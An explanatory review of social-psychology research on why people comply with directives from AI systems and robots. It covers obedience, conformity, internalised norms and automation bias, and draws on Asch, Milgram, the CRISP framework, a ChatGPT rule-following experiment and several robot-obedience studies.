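# When people comply with directives from AI: obedience, conformity, internalised norms and automation bias

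## What does it mean to comply with a machine's directive?

Social psychologists and researchers who study how people interact with computers and robots examine when and why people comply with machine directives. The machine can be any automated system, such as a robot in a laboratory, a chatbot on a phone or a program that assigns work in a warehouse. A directive is any message telling a person what to do, such as an order, a rule, a request or a recommendation. Compliance is doing what a directive says. The definition leaves the motive open because people can comply for quite different reasons, and the reason largely determines what they will do next time.

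Suppose a robot stands on a table where four people are sorting photographs into a box. After an hour it says, "Keep going," and all four do. One woman continues because the organisers put the robot in charge, and she thinks that whoever runs a session may decide when it ends. Her neighbour would rather stop, but the others have carried on and he does not want to be the one who gets up. A second woman has worked with the robot for weeks and has come to believe that people should finish a box once they have begun it. She would go on sorting even if someone unplugged the robot. The man beside her assumes that the robot is keeping count and that the box still has room, and he has not looked at the box in front of him, which is full.

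The woman who defers to the robot's position is obeying. Obedience is compliance with an order because it comes from someone or something that the person treats as an authority. An authority is a source whose say-so people take as a reason to act, apart from the merits of what is said. Her obedience depends on perceived legitimacy, the belief that a source is entitled to give directives, which can lead people to obey even when it is mistaken.

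Her neighbour is conforming. Conformity means shifting one's answers or behaviour towards those of other people without being ordered to. The robot did give an order, but it would have had little effect on him if he had been alone.

The woman who would carry on without the robot has internalised a norm: she accepts it as her own, so it guides her even when nobody is watching or asking. The man who did not look in the box shows automation bias, which means accepting automated output too readily, at the expense of other evidence or one's own checking. His mistake was ignoring a full box, not relying on a machine that counts well. The related term overreliance refers to the result, which is following a machine when it is wrong. Researchers can measure overreliance by comparing people's choices with the right answers.

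### Kelman's three processes and Deutsch and Gerard's two influences

Psychologists drew distinctions of this kind long before experiments with robots. The social psychologist Herbert Kelman began with a doctoral experiment, published in 1953, in which seventh-graders heard a message about comic books that went against their own views and then wrote essays on the subject. Some were strongly encouraged to side with the message and assured of a reward for doing so, while others had a much freer choice. The children under pressure agreed with the message more in their essays, but questionnaires before and after showed that the children with the freer choice changed their minds more.

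Kelman later decided that the split between public agreement and private acceptance was too coarse and replaced it with three processes, which Kelman (2006) sets out in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*. In compliance, a person accepts influence to gain a reward or approval from the other party, or to avoid punishment. In identification, the person accepts it to establish or keep up a relationship that is part of how they see themselves. In internalisation, the person accepts it because the new behaviour or belief fits their own values. The other party's power comes from control over rewards and punishments in compliance, from attractiveness in identification, and from credibility in internalisation.

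Kelman's "compliance" is therefore much narrower than the general term. Someone who does as told out of trust or conviction complies in the general sense but not in Kelman's. None of the people at the sorting table illustrates identification. A fifth person would, if she kept going because she liked being the robot's trusted helper and lost interest once she was no longer in that role.

The scheme is useful because it predicts when the behaviour will appear. Behaviour based on compliance, in Kelman's sense, needs surveillance. Behaviour based on identification needs no observer, but the person must have the relationship in mind. Internalised behaviour needs neither and appears whenever the situation is relevant to the person's values. Kelman (1958), in *Compliance, identification, and internalization*, tested this with Black college freshmen, who heard one of four taped interviews about an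 aspect of the 1954 Supreme Court decision on school segregation. Depending on the interview, the speaker came across as powerful, attractive, credible, or none of these. Students then completed three questionnaires, one under the speaker's surveillance, one with the speaker salient but not watching, and one with the speaker neither watching nor salient. The powerful speaker's influence appeared only under surveillance, the attractive speaker's only while the speaker was salient, and the credible speaker's on all three questionnaires.

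Obedience can span all three categories, as Kelman treats legitimacy as common to them. A legitimate authority has to persuade people only that an act is required, not that it is in their interest. People may infer that requirement from the threat of sanctions, from their role, or from values they share with the authority.

A second distinction is between two ways that other people's answers can influence one's own. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) defines normative influence as "an influence to conform with the positive expectations of another", which works through the wish to be accepted or the fear of disapproval. It defines informational influence as "an influence to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality", which works through the belief that others know better. The man who did not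 want to be first to leave the table was under normative influence. If he had thought that the others had noticed something he had missed, the influence would have been informational. Automation bias seems closely related to informational influence, with a machine supplying the evidence and the person giving it too much weight.

### Telling the motives apart

Researchers can't observe motives directly, and people are poor at reporting their own. But researchers can change the situation and see whether the behaviour continues. They can remove the observer, attribute the same words to a different source, show that the source is wrong, or have everyone else leave the room. The definitions above imply roughly the following.

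| Why the person complies | Nobody can see | A different source gives the directive | The source proves wrong | No other people take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience | Tends to weaken | Stops if the new source lacks authority | Can continue | Continues |
| Conformity, normative | Weakens | Depends on whose approval matters | Can continue | Stops |
| Conformity, informational | Continues | Depends on who seems to know | Stops | Stops, unless their answers are known |
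| Internalised norm | Continues | Continues | Continues, unless the error discredits the norm | Continues |
| Automation bias | Continues | Stops if the new source seems unreliable | Stops, if the person notices | Continues |

No single observation is enough to show why someone complied. Continuing to comply in private, for example, fits an internalised norm and automation bias equally well. Researchers can distinguish these two by switching to a source that seems unreliable, or by showing that the source is wrong. Evidence of error also helps to distinguish automation bias from obedience. People who follow a machine because they think it is right should stop when it is plainly wrong, but people who obey it may continue because they think it is entitled to decide even when it is wrong, much as players accept a referee's bad call.

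Questionnaires also help if they separate descriptive beliefs, about what other people do, from normative beliefs, about what people ought to do or what others approve of. Someone who reads a rule on a screen may come to believe that most people follow it without believing that they should follow it themselves. Only a change in the person's own view of what is right suggests internalisation.

Most experiments on compliance with machines borrow their design from one of two older experiments with people, Asch's on conformity and Milgram's on obedience. Both used scripted actors to deceive participants. Many of the machine versions also use deception, through a Wizard-of-Oz setup in which a hidden person or a script produces what participants take to be a machine's behaviour.

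### Asch's line task

The social psychologist Solomon Asch wanted a question so easy that nobody could get it wrong alone. *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) gives the fullest account of his experiment. A group of young men in a classroom compared a vertical line on one card with three lines on another and took turns calling out the number of the line that matched. All but one of them were working for Asch. The real participant sat next to last, so he heard nearly all the other answers before giving his own. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the others agreed on a wrong line, which was off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. They did not argue with the participant, stare at him or act surprised at his answers.

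Across 123 male students at three colleges, 36.8% of answers on those 12 rounds were errors in the majority's direction, compared with under 1% in a control group of 37 students who wrote their answers down alone. This conformity rate is a share of answers, not of people. Twenty-nine of the 123 students never gave way, and six gave way every time. Asch stressed that most answers stayed correct.

That number is cited as both 37% and 32%. The 37% is rounded from 36.8%, the result for the 123 students, and Asch's popular article *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) gives the same figure. The 32% comes from an earlier report, *Effects of group pressure upon the modification and distortion of judgments* (Asch, 1951), in which 68% of answers were correct and 32% were not. Textbook accounts sometimes mix the two. For example, *Conformity*, by Adetula, Adetula and colleagues, attaches the 32% to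 the 123 students.

The 1955 article also reports how errors changed when Asch varied the size of the majority. One opponent had little effect (3.6% errors), two produced 13.6%, three produced 31.8%, and larger majorities added little. Giving the participant one truthful partner cut errors to a quarter of their former level. In interviews afterwards, some of those who yielded said they had concluded that they were wrong and the group was right, which is informational influence. Others took their disagreement as a sign of some defect in themselves and tried to hide it. A few gave a reason that had little to do with the group, saying they had not wanted to spoil the experimenter's results.

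Deutsch and Gerard used the same task to separate these influences. In one condition, participants sat face to face with three actors. In another, they sat behind partitions, pressed buttons, and watched lamps that supposedly showed the others' choices. An accomplice actually controlled the lamps. In 24 rounds where the majority was wrong, the average participant made 7.08 errors towards the majority face to face and 5.92 behind the partition. A third condition kept the partitions but promised theatre tickets to the groups with the fewest errors, yet the average rose to 12.47. Seven of the fifteen participants spoke unprompted of an obligation to the others.

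Anonymity therefore removed only part of the effect. The rest may be informational, although Deutsch and Gerard concede that some participants did not realise their answers were anonymous. Their simplest intervention, having face-to-face participants write their own answer on an unsigned sheet before hearing the others, reduced errors far more than anonymity did, from 7.08 to 1.67.

Asch's basic result has held up. Adetula and colleagues describe a 2023 replication by Franzen and Mader in Switzerland, which found an error rate of 33%, or 25% when each correct answer earned one Swiss franc. They also cite a 1996 meta-analysis of 133 studies by Bond and Smith, in which the effect shrank over the decades and was larger in collectivist cultures. So a study that finds less conformity to machines than Asch found to people doesn't show that machines have less influence. To show that, it would need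 its own comparison with a human group, tested at the same time on the same task.

### Milgram's shock experiment

Unlike Asch's groups, Stanley Milgram's experimenter gave direct orders. For *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 from the New Haven area for what they believed was a Yale study of memory. Each man drew lots with an actor, in a draw rigged to make the participant the "teacher" and the actor the "learner". The learner was strapped into a chair in the next room. The teacher had to give him an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time on a panel of 30 switches marked from 15 to 450 volts. The only real shock was a 45-volt sample that the teacher received beforehand.

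In this version the learner made no protest until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and was silent after that. The experimenter, in a grey technician's coat, told the teacher to count silence as a wrong answer. If the teacher balked, the experimenter used four scripted prods, moving to the next only when the last had failed. The first simply asked him to continue, and the second told him that the experiment required it. The third called it "absolutely essential" to go on, and the fourth told him that he had no other choice. A teacher who still refused was free to stop, and he kept his $4.50 either way.

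Twenty-six of the 40 men, or 65%, went to 450 volts, and nobody stopped before 300. Yale psychology students who read a description of the setup had predicted that about 1% would go to the end. Many of the men who continued were visibly distressed. They sweated, trembled, stuttered and laughed uncontrollably, and some called the experiment senseless while pressing the next switch.

The 65% obedience rate comes from one version of Milgram's experiment. Uzelac and Yang report in *Obedience to Authority* that obedience ranged from 0% to 92.5% across his many variations, with an average of about 43%.

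Ethical rules no longer allow the full procedure, so later researchers mostly use a shortened one that the psychologist Jerry Burger published in 2009. Burger used a different version of Milgram's experiment, in which the learner protests aloud at 150 volts, and ended the session once it was clear whether the participant would go on. He chose that point because most of Milgram's participants who got past 150 volts had continued to the end. Burger also screened out vulnerable people, told participants several times that they could leave and keep their money, and cut the sample shock to 15 volts. Uzelac and Yang recount that 70% were ready to continue, against 82.5% at the same point in Milgram's version, but the difference was not statistically significant. Seeing another person refuse made no difference, unlike having a truthful partner in Asch's experiment. A 2015 Polish study that used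 Burger's procedure found 90% full compliance. These figures are not comparable with Milgram's 65%, because they measure willingness to continue past a first protest, while his measures willingness to reach the last switch.

### Submission or shared purpose

Researchers still disagree about what the 26 men were doing. Milgram later proposed that people under authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of another's wishes and hand over responsibility for what they do. On the rival account, "engaged followership", participants believed in the scientific purpose and kept going because they identified with it. Milgram's 1963 paper already contains a basis for both, since it lists the study's worthy aim and Yale's reputation alongside a deep-seated tendency to obey legitimate authorities.

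Critics of the agentic state point first to participants' distress, which does not look like the calm of people who have stopped feeling responsible. In a 2018 virtual-reality version of the experiment, participants tried to help the learner by stressing the right answers even as they obeyed. This is evidence against the strong claim that obedient people stop caring about the victim, but it is weaker evidence against the plain idea of obedience, since people can follow orders while distressed. Uzelac and Yang report from a 2014 meta-analysis that variations affecting the legitimacy of the scientific enterprise changed obedience most. That finding does little to help the critics because both accounts predict it, since a less legitimate laboratory has both less authority and a less attractive purpose.

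The prods are a better test of whether people were submitting to commands. If they were, the most commanding prod should have worked best, but compliance fell as the prods grew more forceful. Milgram's procedure makes this result hard to interpret, because only people who had already refused three times heard the fourth prod. But Uzelac and Yang also cite a 2014 experiment by Haslam, Reicher and Birney that used a different objectionable task. Appeals to the scientific goal predicted that people would carry on, while prods that sounded like orders did not. This favours engaged followership, at least for volunteers in a laboratory. An Open University article based on audiotapes of 140 of Milgram's sessions mentions a third theory, that the experimenter in effect coerced participants in a traumatic situation.

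If engaged followership is right, some of what Milgram called obedience was not obedience in the strict sense, because the participants were acting on their own judgement that the project was worthwhile. The same doubt applies when a robot replaces the experimenter. The submission account requires that people who keep going treat the robot as an authority, but under engaged followership the robot needs no authority of its own, and it may be enough that it represents a university laboratory whose work they want to see succeed.

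## Do people follow a rule just because an AI set it?

If people follow an AI's rule because they see the AI as an authority, fewer should follow the same rule when it comes from someone with no special standing, whereas people who have internalised a respect for rules should follow it whoever sets it. *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) tested this with a pointless rule that cost people money to follow. About half of the participants were told that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the rest that an ordinary person had. Nearly two-thirds of each group complied. Attributing the rule to ChatGPT therefore made little difference to compliance, but why people complied is less clear, because the researchers themselves presented the rule to everyone.

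### The CRISP framework

The experiment builds on a framework called CRISP, which Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) set out in *Why people follow rules*. The C stands for conformity with a rule, meaning compliance in general. The framework treats C as a function of four motives:

- R is intrinsic respect for rules. The person follows the rule because it is a rule, whatever anyone else does or thinks.
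- I is extrinsic incentives, such as a fine for breaking the rule or the money that following it costs.
- S is social expectations, which covers the person's descriptive and normative beliefs about the rule.
- P is social preferences, meaning concern for other people whom a violation would affect.

A driver waiting at a red light may have all four motives. A camera might catch her, a pedestrian might be about to cross, other drivers might disapprove, and she might think that people should stop at red lights. If there is no camera or pedestrian and she is late for work, her incentives favour driving on. If she still waits, only R and S can explain it in this framework. Social expectations can still apply on an empty road, because she can believe that most people would wait, or that they would think badly of her for not waiting.

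Gächter and colleagues tested roughly this situation by adapting a task that the economists Kimbrough and Vostroknutov introduced in 2016. Participants moved a circle across a screen to a red traffic light and then on to a finishing line, losing money every second. The instructions said the rule was to wait for green. Waiting cost people about half of what they could have earned, yet 70% waited, even though jumping the light hurt nobody and carried no penalty. When the researchers first made participants work out what each choice would earn them, the share fell to 58%, so some of the compliance was probably habit or inattention.

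Similar tasks have produced similar rates of rule-following. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov found rates of 62.5% in their original version and 58% in a later task, where the rule was to put balls into the bucket that paid less. In *Group identity and peer effects in rule-following*, Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues had people move a token down one branch of a Y-shaped maze, and between 51% and 62% took the branch the rule prescribed.

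Gächter and colleagues then added the missing motives one at a time. When jumping the light also cancelled a $1 donation to the Red Cross, compliance rose from 55% to 61%. Adding a 10% risk of losing all earnings for a violation barely changed it (62%), while a 90% risk raised it to 78%. Most of the compliance therefore occurred even without a conventional reason to comply.

To separate respect for rules (R) from social expectations (S), the researchers asked another group what they would do in five scenarios, where the share of others who disapproved of breaking the rule rose from 0–20% to 81–100%. A separate group answered the same question for scenarios that varied how many others followed the rule. The answers could affect participants' pay. In the baseline task, 22% to 23% of people complied in all five scenarios, and Gächter and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on respect for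 rules.

CRISP has no letter for authority, so this measure cannot separate obedience from respect for rules. Someone who complies in all five scenarios because a researcher stated the rule counts towards R, just like someone who thinks that rules deserve to be followed. This happens because R is whatever remains after accounting for the other three motives.

### The coins task

Suri and colleagues recruited 977 Americans in December 2025 through Prolific, an online platform where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant saw 20 coins worth $0.10 each on a screen. One coin vanished every second until the participant pressed a stop button, and the participant kept whatever was left. The screen also showed a minus sign that would at some point turn into a plus. The rule was to press the button only after the sign changed.

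The change came after 12 seconds, but the researchers did not tell people the timing in advance. People who stopped at once could keep $2.00, while people who followed the rule could keep at most eight coins, or $0.80, so obeying cost $1.20. Breaking the rule saved no time, because everyone had to wait out the remaining seconds before moving on, and it affected no one else. In CRISP's terms, I was negative and P was zero.

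Before they could start, participants had to correctly state how much money they would receive in two example situations and who had chosen the rule. Following the rule cost less than it appears to, because the study had four parts that could earn a bonus and the researchers paid each person for only one, drawn at random. If each part was equally likely to be drawn, following the rule cost 30 cents on average.

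ChatGPT had a small role in the study. The researchers wrote the rule themselves, then asked a free version of ChatGPT, running GPT-5 mini, whether it would introduce it. They asked in 100 separate chats, and the answer was yes in 45. For the human version, they relied on an earlier pilot in which 28.2% of 291 Prolific users had said they would introduce the rule. When the researchers later tried GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, the answer was consistently no. Participants knew none of this and never interacted with ChatGPT. They read a sentence in the researchers' instructions that attributed the rule to it.

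Participants did take in the sentence. On a five-point scale, those in the human condition tended to agree that they had experienced the rule as coming from a real person (average 3.43), while those in the ChatGPT condition tended to disagree (2.45).

### How equal is equal?

Compliance was 64.27% under ChatGPT's rule and 63.88% under the person's. Suri and colleagues had predicted more compliance with the person's rule, but the difference of 0.39 percentage points was in the other direction and far from statistically significant.

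A non-significant difference isn't evidence that two things are the same, since a small or noisy study can miss a large difference. So the researchers also ran an equivalence test, setting the smallest difference worth caring about at 6.7 points in either direction. The test checks whether the data rule out differences that large in both directions, which they do if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −6.7 and +6.7 points. Calculated from the published shares and group sizes, the interval runs from about 4.7 points less compliance with ChatGPT to about 5.4 points more, so the result passes.

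How much this means depends on the bound, which comes from a related experiment on political division. In *The Resilience of Rule Compliance in a Polarized Society*, Suri, Gächter and colleagues (2026) gave the coins task to 8,340 Americans between May 2024 and April 2025. Compliance was 57.8% when the instructions named no author for the rule, which implied that the experimenter had set it, and 53.1% when they attributed the rule to another Prolific user. The gap was 4.65 points (90% interval 2.6 to 6.7), and the researchers used the top of that interval as their bound. They defend this choice by noting that compliance in comparable studies already varies between 58% and 65%.

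That bound is generous. If it were set at the best estimate of 4.65 points, the comparison between ChatGPT and a person would narrowly fail the test. The experiment rules out a large advantage or handicap for ChatGPT, but not one about as big as the effect of having the experimenter as the rule's apparent author.

The 64% for ChatGPT and the 57.8% for experimenters also don't show that people defer more to ChatGPT, because compliance differed by about 9 points between two runs of almost the same set-up. A rule from a Prolific user of undisclosed politics got 55% compliance in the polarisation experiment, while nearly the same condition got 63.88% in the ChatGPT experiment. That difference is larger than the equivalence bound.

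The paper's title refers to authority figures, but the person ChatGPT was compared with was an anonymous Prolific user, who had no more right to set rules than the participant did. One would expect equal compliance if neither source had any authority, so the result doesn't show that people would treat ChatGPT like a manager or an official. Participants with more favourable attitudes to AI were also no more likely to follow ChatGPT's rule and wait for the sign. If people had been deferring to ChatGPT as an authority, one would expect at least some link between attitudes and compliance.

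### What people do when others disapprove

After the task, participants estimated, for each of the five scenarios, first others' disapproval of violations and then others' compliance. By then they knew exactly what following the rule would cost.

| | ChatGPT's rule | A person's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Comply if 0–20% of others disapprove of violations | 43.9% | 44.3% |
| Comply if 81–100% disapprove | 73.9% | 79.6% |
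| Comply if 0–20% of others follow the rule | 43.7% | 47.1% |
| Comply if 81–100% follow it | 65.9% | 69.6% |
| Always comply, however many disapprove | 34.9% | 37.4% |
| Never comply, however many disapprove | 17.7% | 15.1% |
| Always comply, however many follow the rule | 30.6% | 33.7% |
| Never comply, however many follow the rule | 21.8% | 19.8% |

Compliance is 30 points higher under ChatGPT's rule, and 35 points higher under the person's, when almost everybody disapproves rather than almost nobody. People can evidently feel social pressure from others to follow a rule attributed to a machine, even though nobody else is present. Between 36% and 39% of participants switched from breaking the rule to following it as disapproval grew. A small share responded in ways that are hard to interpret, such as complying less when more people disapproved.

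Compliance was slightly lower under ChatGPT's rule at every level of disapproval, by up to about 6 points, but none of these gaps is significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers ran the equivalence test only on the actual choice in the coins task, so the scenario results show no clear differences but don't establish that compliance was equivalent.

The two groups also held similar beliefs about the rule. On average, participants guessed that 68% of others had followed ChatGPT's rule and that 67% had followed the person's, both slightly too high. When asked what people should do in such situations, the median participant in each group said "always follow the rule". Participants who gave answers like that, or who expected more compliance from others, were more likely to have complied themselves. The researchers asked these questions after the coins task, so some participants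 may have been justifying what they had just done.

### Closeness to the rule setter

Suri and colleagues also measured how close participants felt to each possible rule setter. Participants moved a slider until the overlap between two circles, one for themselves and one for ChatGPT, matched how connected they felt. They did the same for a Prolific user. On a scale from 1 (no overlap) to 11 (nearly complete overlap), people felt more distant from ChatGPT, at 3.9 on average, than from a Prolific user, at 5.7.

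In the scenarios, people who felt closer to ChatGPT were more likely to say they would follow its rule, with compliance rising by about two percentage points for each extra point on the closeness scale. When 81–100% of others disapproved of violations, 82% of those who felt relatively close said they would comply, compared with 66% of those who felt relatively distant. The gap was nearly as large, at 14 points, when almost nobody disapproved. This suggests that people who felt close were more compliant throughout and not much more responsive to disapproval, although Suri and colleagues say that close participants are more strongly influenced by what others think.

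The link was weaker in the actual coins task. With ChatGPT's rule, 66.8% of the close group and 61.7% of the distant group complied, compared with 65.7% and 62.0% with the person's rule. Neither difference between the groups is statistically significant, but this may be because the sample was too small. Suri and colleagues found a similar gap, 55.7% against 50.3%, in the much larger polarisation experiment, where it was significant.

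People felt more distant from ChatGPT than from a Prolific user but complied with it just as much. Closeness could still affect compliance, because the expected effect is far too small for this experiment to detect. In the larger experiment, compliance rose by about one percentage point per point of closeness, so the difference in closeness would reduce compliance with ChatGPT by less than two percentage points.

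All of this evidence is correlational, because nobody assigned people to feel close to ChatGPT. According to the polarisation study, a causal link is plausible because breaking a rule once in a short online task is unlikely to change how close someone feels to a whole group. That addresses the possibility that compliance causes closeness, but a third factor could still cause both. Agreeable people, for instance, may report more overlap with everyone and also follow more rules. A researcher could test for a causal link by giving some participants a friendly conversation with the chatbot before it set the rule.

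### Respect for rules or obedience to the researchers?

ChatGPT's own authority explains little here, so people seem to have applied a general respect for rules to whatever rule they met. In the University of Amsterdam's *Why we follow rules even when no one's watching* (2025), Molleman says that people act partly "out of a sincere belief in the legitimacy of rules". Roughly a third of participants in the ChatGPT experiment complied in every scenario, which fits this reading. So does the polarisation experiment, in which people followed a political opponent's rule almost exactly as often as one from a member of their own party (52.3% and 52.6%). They did so in a presidential election year, while reporting that they felt very distant from the other side.

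A rival explanation is that the researchers were effectively the source of the rule every time. Whether the rule came from ChatGPT, an opponent or a stranger, the researchers wrote the instructions, announced that "There is a rule for this", ran the software and paid the participants. People may have waited for the sign because they thought the researchers wanted them to, much as Milgram's volunteers may have kept going for the sake of the science. Gächter and colleagues accept that compliance in their experiments is a kind of "experimenter-demand effect", in which people do what they think the experimenter wants. They don't regard this as a flaw, since a rule is itself a demand. But it matters if the question is whether people are following the rule or the person who announces it.

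The polarisation experiment offers the most direct evidence for the rival reading, because compliance was 4.65 points higher when the experimenter was the implied author of the rule. That difference may not capture all of the researchers' influence, since they still presented the rule when someone else was named as its author. The remaining 53% therefore can't simply be credited to respect for rules and social expectations. The difference could also have another cause, as a rule picked by a random stranger may look more arbitrary.

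If people were obeying the researchers, however, a rule should get more compliance in a laboratory, where the researchers know who each participant is, than on an anonymous online platform. Gächter and colleagues ran their traffic light task with students at the University of Nottingham and found 60.2% compliance, against 58% online. This result doesn't support the obedience explanation, but the test is weak because, with only 103 students, the true laboratory rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 70%.

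To distinguish the two readings, an experiment could include a condition that makes clear the rule is not the researchers' own. The researchers' instructions would explain the coins and the sign without mentioning a rule. An AI would then state the rule in its own message, and the researchers would say that they did not write it and don't mind whether anyone follows it. If about as many people still waited, they would be showing respect for rules. If compliance fell sharply, the coins task would mostly be measuring obedience to researchers.

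A disclaimer might also suggest that nobody else will follow the rule, which would lower compliance through S, so the researchers would have to measure people's beliefs again. They would also need a matching condition with a human rule setter, to see whether any drop was specific to AI, and a group with no rule, because some people may wait for the sign out of curiosity. Until someone runs such a study, the experiment is good evidence that people did not need a human author to follow the rule, but much weaker evidence that they would follow an AI's rule without human researchers behind it.

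### What the missing stakes leave out

The features that make the coins task a clean test also make it unlike most situations in which an AI might give a directive. The rule served no purpose and breaking it harmed nobody. Participants met it once, for a few seconds, and could not question it. Outside the laboratory, directives often come with pay or penalties, and following them can help or hurt other people. In the traffic light experiments, a likely penalty and a donation at risk together raised compliance by more than 20 points. Nobody has used the coins task to test whether those motives work equally well when an AI sets the rule. People might worry less about letting down a machine, or doubt that it understands whom its rule affects. Suri and colleagues suggest testing rules that carry moral weight, or that benefit or harm the rule setter, and letting participants choose whether an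 AI sets the rules.

An experiment on political polarisation suggests that the rule setter's identity matters more when people have a reason to care about motives. IZA, a labour economics institute in Bonn, reports that participants complied less with restrictions from the other political side than with identical ones from their own. They thought the other side was more likely to be trying to harm them or exert power over them, and once the researchers controlled for this suspicion, the difference in compliance disappeared. A rule about vanishing coins gives people little reason to question ChatGPT's motives. They might well question an AI's motives if it belonged to their landlord or insurer and the rule made them give up something they needed.

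## Do people obey a machine that tells them to continue?

In the coins task, ChatGPT was only a name attached to a rule, and anyone could break the rule without defending the choice. Obedience experiments put people under more pressure because a machine gives orders aloud and orders people to continue when they try to stop. In an early experiment, 46% of participants kept at a boring task for 80 minutes when a robot was in charge, compared with 86% when a man was. In a later experiment with electric shocks, 90% obeyed a robot and 90% obeyed a professor. The equal rates are weaker evidence than they seem, and in both experiments people may have been obeying the university rather than the robot.

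### Renaming files for Jim

In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013) asked people at the University of Manitoba to change the extensions of image files from .jpg to .png by hand. The researchers told participants that a machine-learning system needed as many examples as they could supply, but actually wanted to see what happened when someone tried to leave. The batches grew from 10 files to 5,000, and participants did not know how many there would be.

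Half of the participants worked under a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat, and the other half under a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 cm tall with a childlike voice. Both were called Jim. The robot sat on a desk, looked around the room and gestured as it spoke. An operator next door chose the robot's words and movements, an arrangement known as a Wizard-of-Oz setup. A light on the robot's chest blinked to suggest that it was thinking, which gave the operator time to reply.

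Whenever a participant tried to quit, Jim responded with a series of prods, which two of the researchers list in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014). The prods were, in order, "Please continue. We need more data", "We haven't collected enough data yet", "It's essential that you continue" and "The experiment requires that you continue". The session ended if the person still objected after the fourth. If someone went back to work and protested again later, Jim started again from the first prod. The researchers had told everyone three times that they were free to leave once they felt they had supplied enough data.

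The percentages match 12 of 14 people obeying the man and 6 of 13 obeying the robot. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for the 40-point gap runs from about 4 to 65 points. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that people were more likely to obey the man, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

Participants argued with the robot and proposed compromises, and some carried on even though they suspected it was broken. They also complained more crudely to the robot than to the man, sometimes swearing at it. Vice's *A Robot Made Me Do It* reports that 76% considered the robot a legitimate authority but only 46% stayed to the end, so believing that it was entitled to give orders was evidently not enough to keep everyone working.

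In *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, the same team (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) compared the human experimenter with the Nao, a disc-shaped Roomba and a robot that looked like a computer server. With the Roomba, 38% of participants worked to the end, and with the server, 50% did. The rates for the human experimenter and the Nao are identical to those of 2013, presumably because they come from the same sessions, so they are not an independent replication.

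The researchers found no effect on obedience from the robot's body, or from whether people thought it was autonomous or remote-controlled. They suggest that obedience may be more closely tied to how much authority people see in the robot. That is a correlation, and obedience could be the cause, since someone who has just spent 80 minutes renaming files has a reason to decide that the robot was in charge.

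### Electric shocks from a robot or a professor

*Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) used Burger's shortened version of Milgram's procedure. Twenty people took orders from a professor and another twenty from a humanoid robot. Ten buttons supposedly delivered shocks, with the last at 150 volts.

Eighteen people in the professor's group and eighteen in the robot's group pressed all ten buttons. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, the two who defied the professor stopped at buttons 7 and 9, and the two who defied the robot both stopped at button 8.

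The tie does not rule out a large real difference. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 21 percentage points less obedience to the robot to about 21 points more. Two people refused the professor, so nine of the 20 would have had to refuse the robot for the difference to be significant on Fisher's exact test. Eight refusals, which would have put obedience to the robot at 60%, would not have been enough.

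A ceiling effect makes this worse. When nearly everyone obeys the professor, the procedure can't show whether he has just enough authority or far more than he needs. A robot with much less authority might still get people through ten buttons. The procedure itself also seems to produce the high rate. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, again found that 90% of participants in the standard role (36 of 40) reached 150 volts under a human authority.

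More participants would narrow the interval but would not remove the ceiling effect. A better test would start from a version in which only about half of people obey a human, so that a weaker authority could produce a detectable drop in obedience. Putting the learner in the room could bring obedience closer to that level, because Dolinski found that the learner's physical presence reduced obedience in a study with 40 people in each of four conditions.

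### Why did the robot lag behind in only one experiment?

The results may differ because one task was tedious and the other harmful, but the experiments also took place in different countries about a decade apart, with different robots and different people in charge. A second Polish experiment helps because it came from the same university as the shock study but used Manitoba's task. In *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) had people rename files under the supervision of a person or a Pepper, a humanoid robot larger than the Nao. The supervisor prodded participants who showed reluctance, such as pausing for more than ten seconds. Obedience was 63% under the robot and 75% under the person.

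People also worked more slowly for the robot. SWPS University, where the researchers work, gives averages of 82 seconds per file under the robot and 23 under the person, with 224 and 355 files completed. If everyone had taken three and a half times as long under the robot, they would have finished far fewer than 224 files, so probably a few participants had almost stopped working and pulled up the average time. They may have been resisting without quitting, which wouldn't show up in a count of who stayed to the end.

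The first of two studies in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021), by a group that included the US Air Force Academy, measured how long people complied rather than how many did. Sixty people practised spotting hostile vehicles in blurry radar images, coached by a woman, a Nao robot or a modified Roomba. The robots ran on a program, with no hidden operator. Whenever participants asked to move on to the test, the coach urged them to practise more, and only the fifth request ended the session. Between the first request and the fifth, people practised for an average of 21.5 minutes with the woman and just under 10 minutes with either robot. The researchers excluded seven people who had not finished within the hour. These may have been some of the most compliant, so the averages could be too low.

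Unlike the Polish participants who renamed files, these participants worked as carefully for a robot as for a person, with similar accuracy and time spent on each image, but they gave up sooner for the robot. A second study, with 91 Air Force cadets trained to follow a chain of command, also found less compliance with robots.

| Experiment | What people had to do | Robot in charge | Person in charge |
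|---|---|---|---|
| Cormier and colleagues, 2013 | Rename files for up to 80 minutes | 46% obeyed to the end | 86% |
| *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, 2021, first study | Keep practising on radar images | Just under 10 minutes | 21.5 minutes |
| Grzyb and colleagues, 2023 | Press ten shock buttons | 90% obeyed to the end | 90% |
| Maj and colleagues, 2025 | Rename files | 63% obeyed | 75% |

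The three experiments that report percentages may not conflict. If people were about 12 percentage points less obedient to robots than to humans in every setting, that would fit the second Polish experiment exactly and lie inside the confidence intervals for the Manitoba gap and the shock study's finding of no difference. The radar results suggest that the gap is real for dull tasks, and probably not small. It is unknown whether the gap disappears when people are ordered to harm someone, because the shock study could easily have missed a gap of 12 points.

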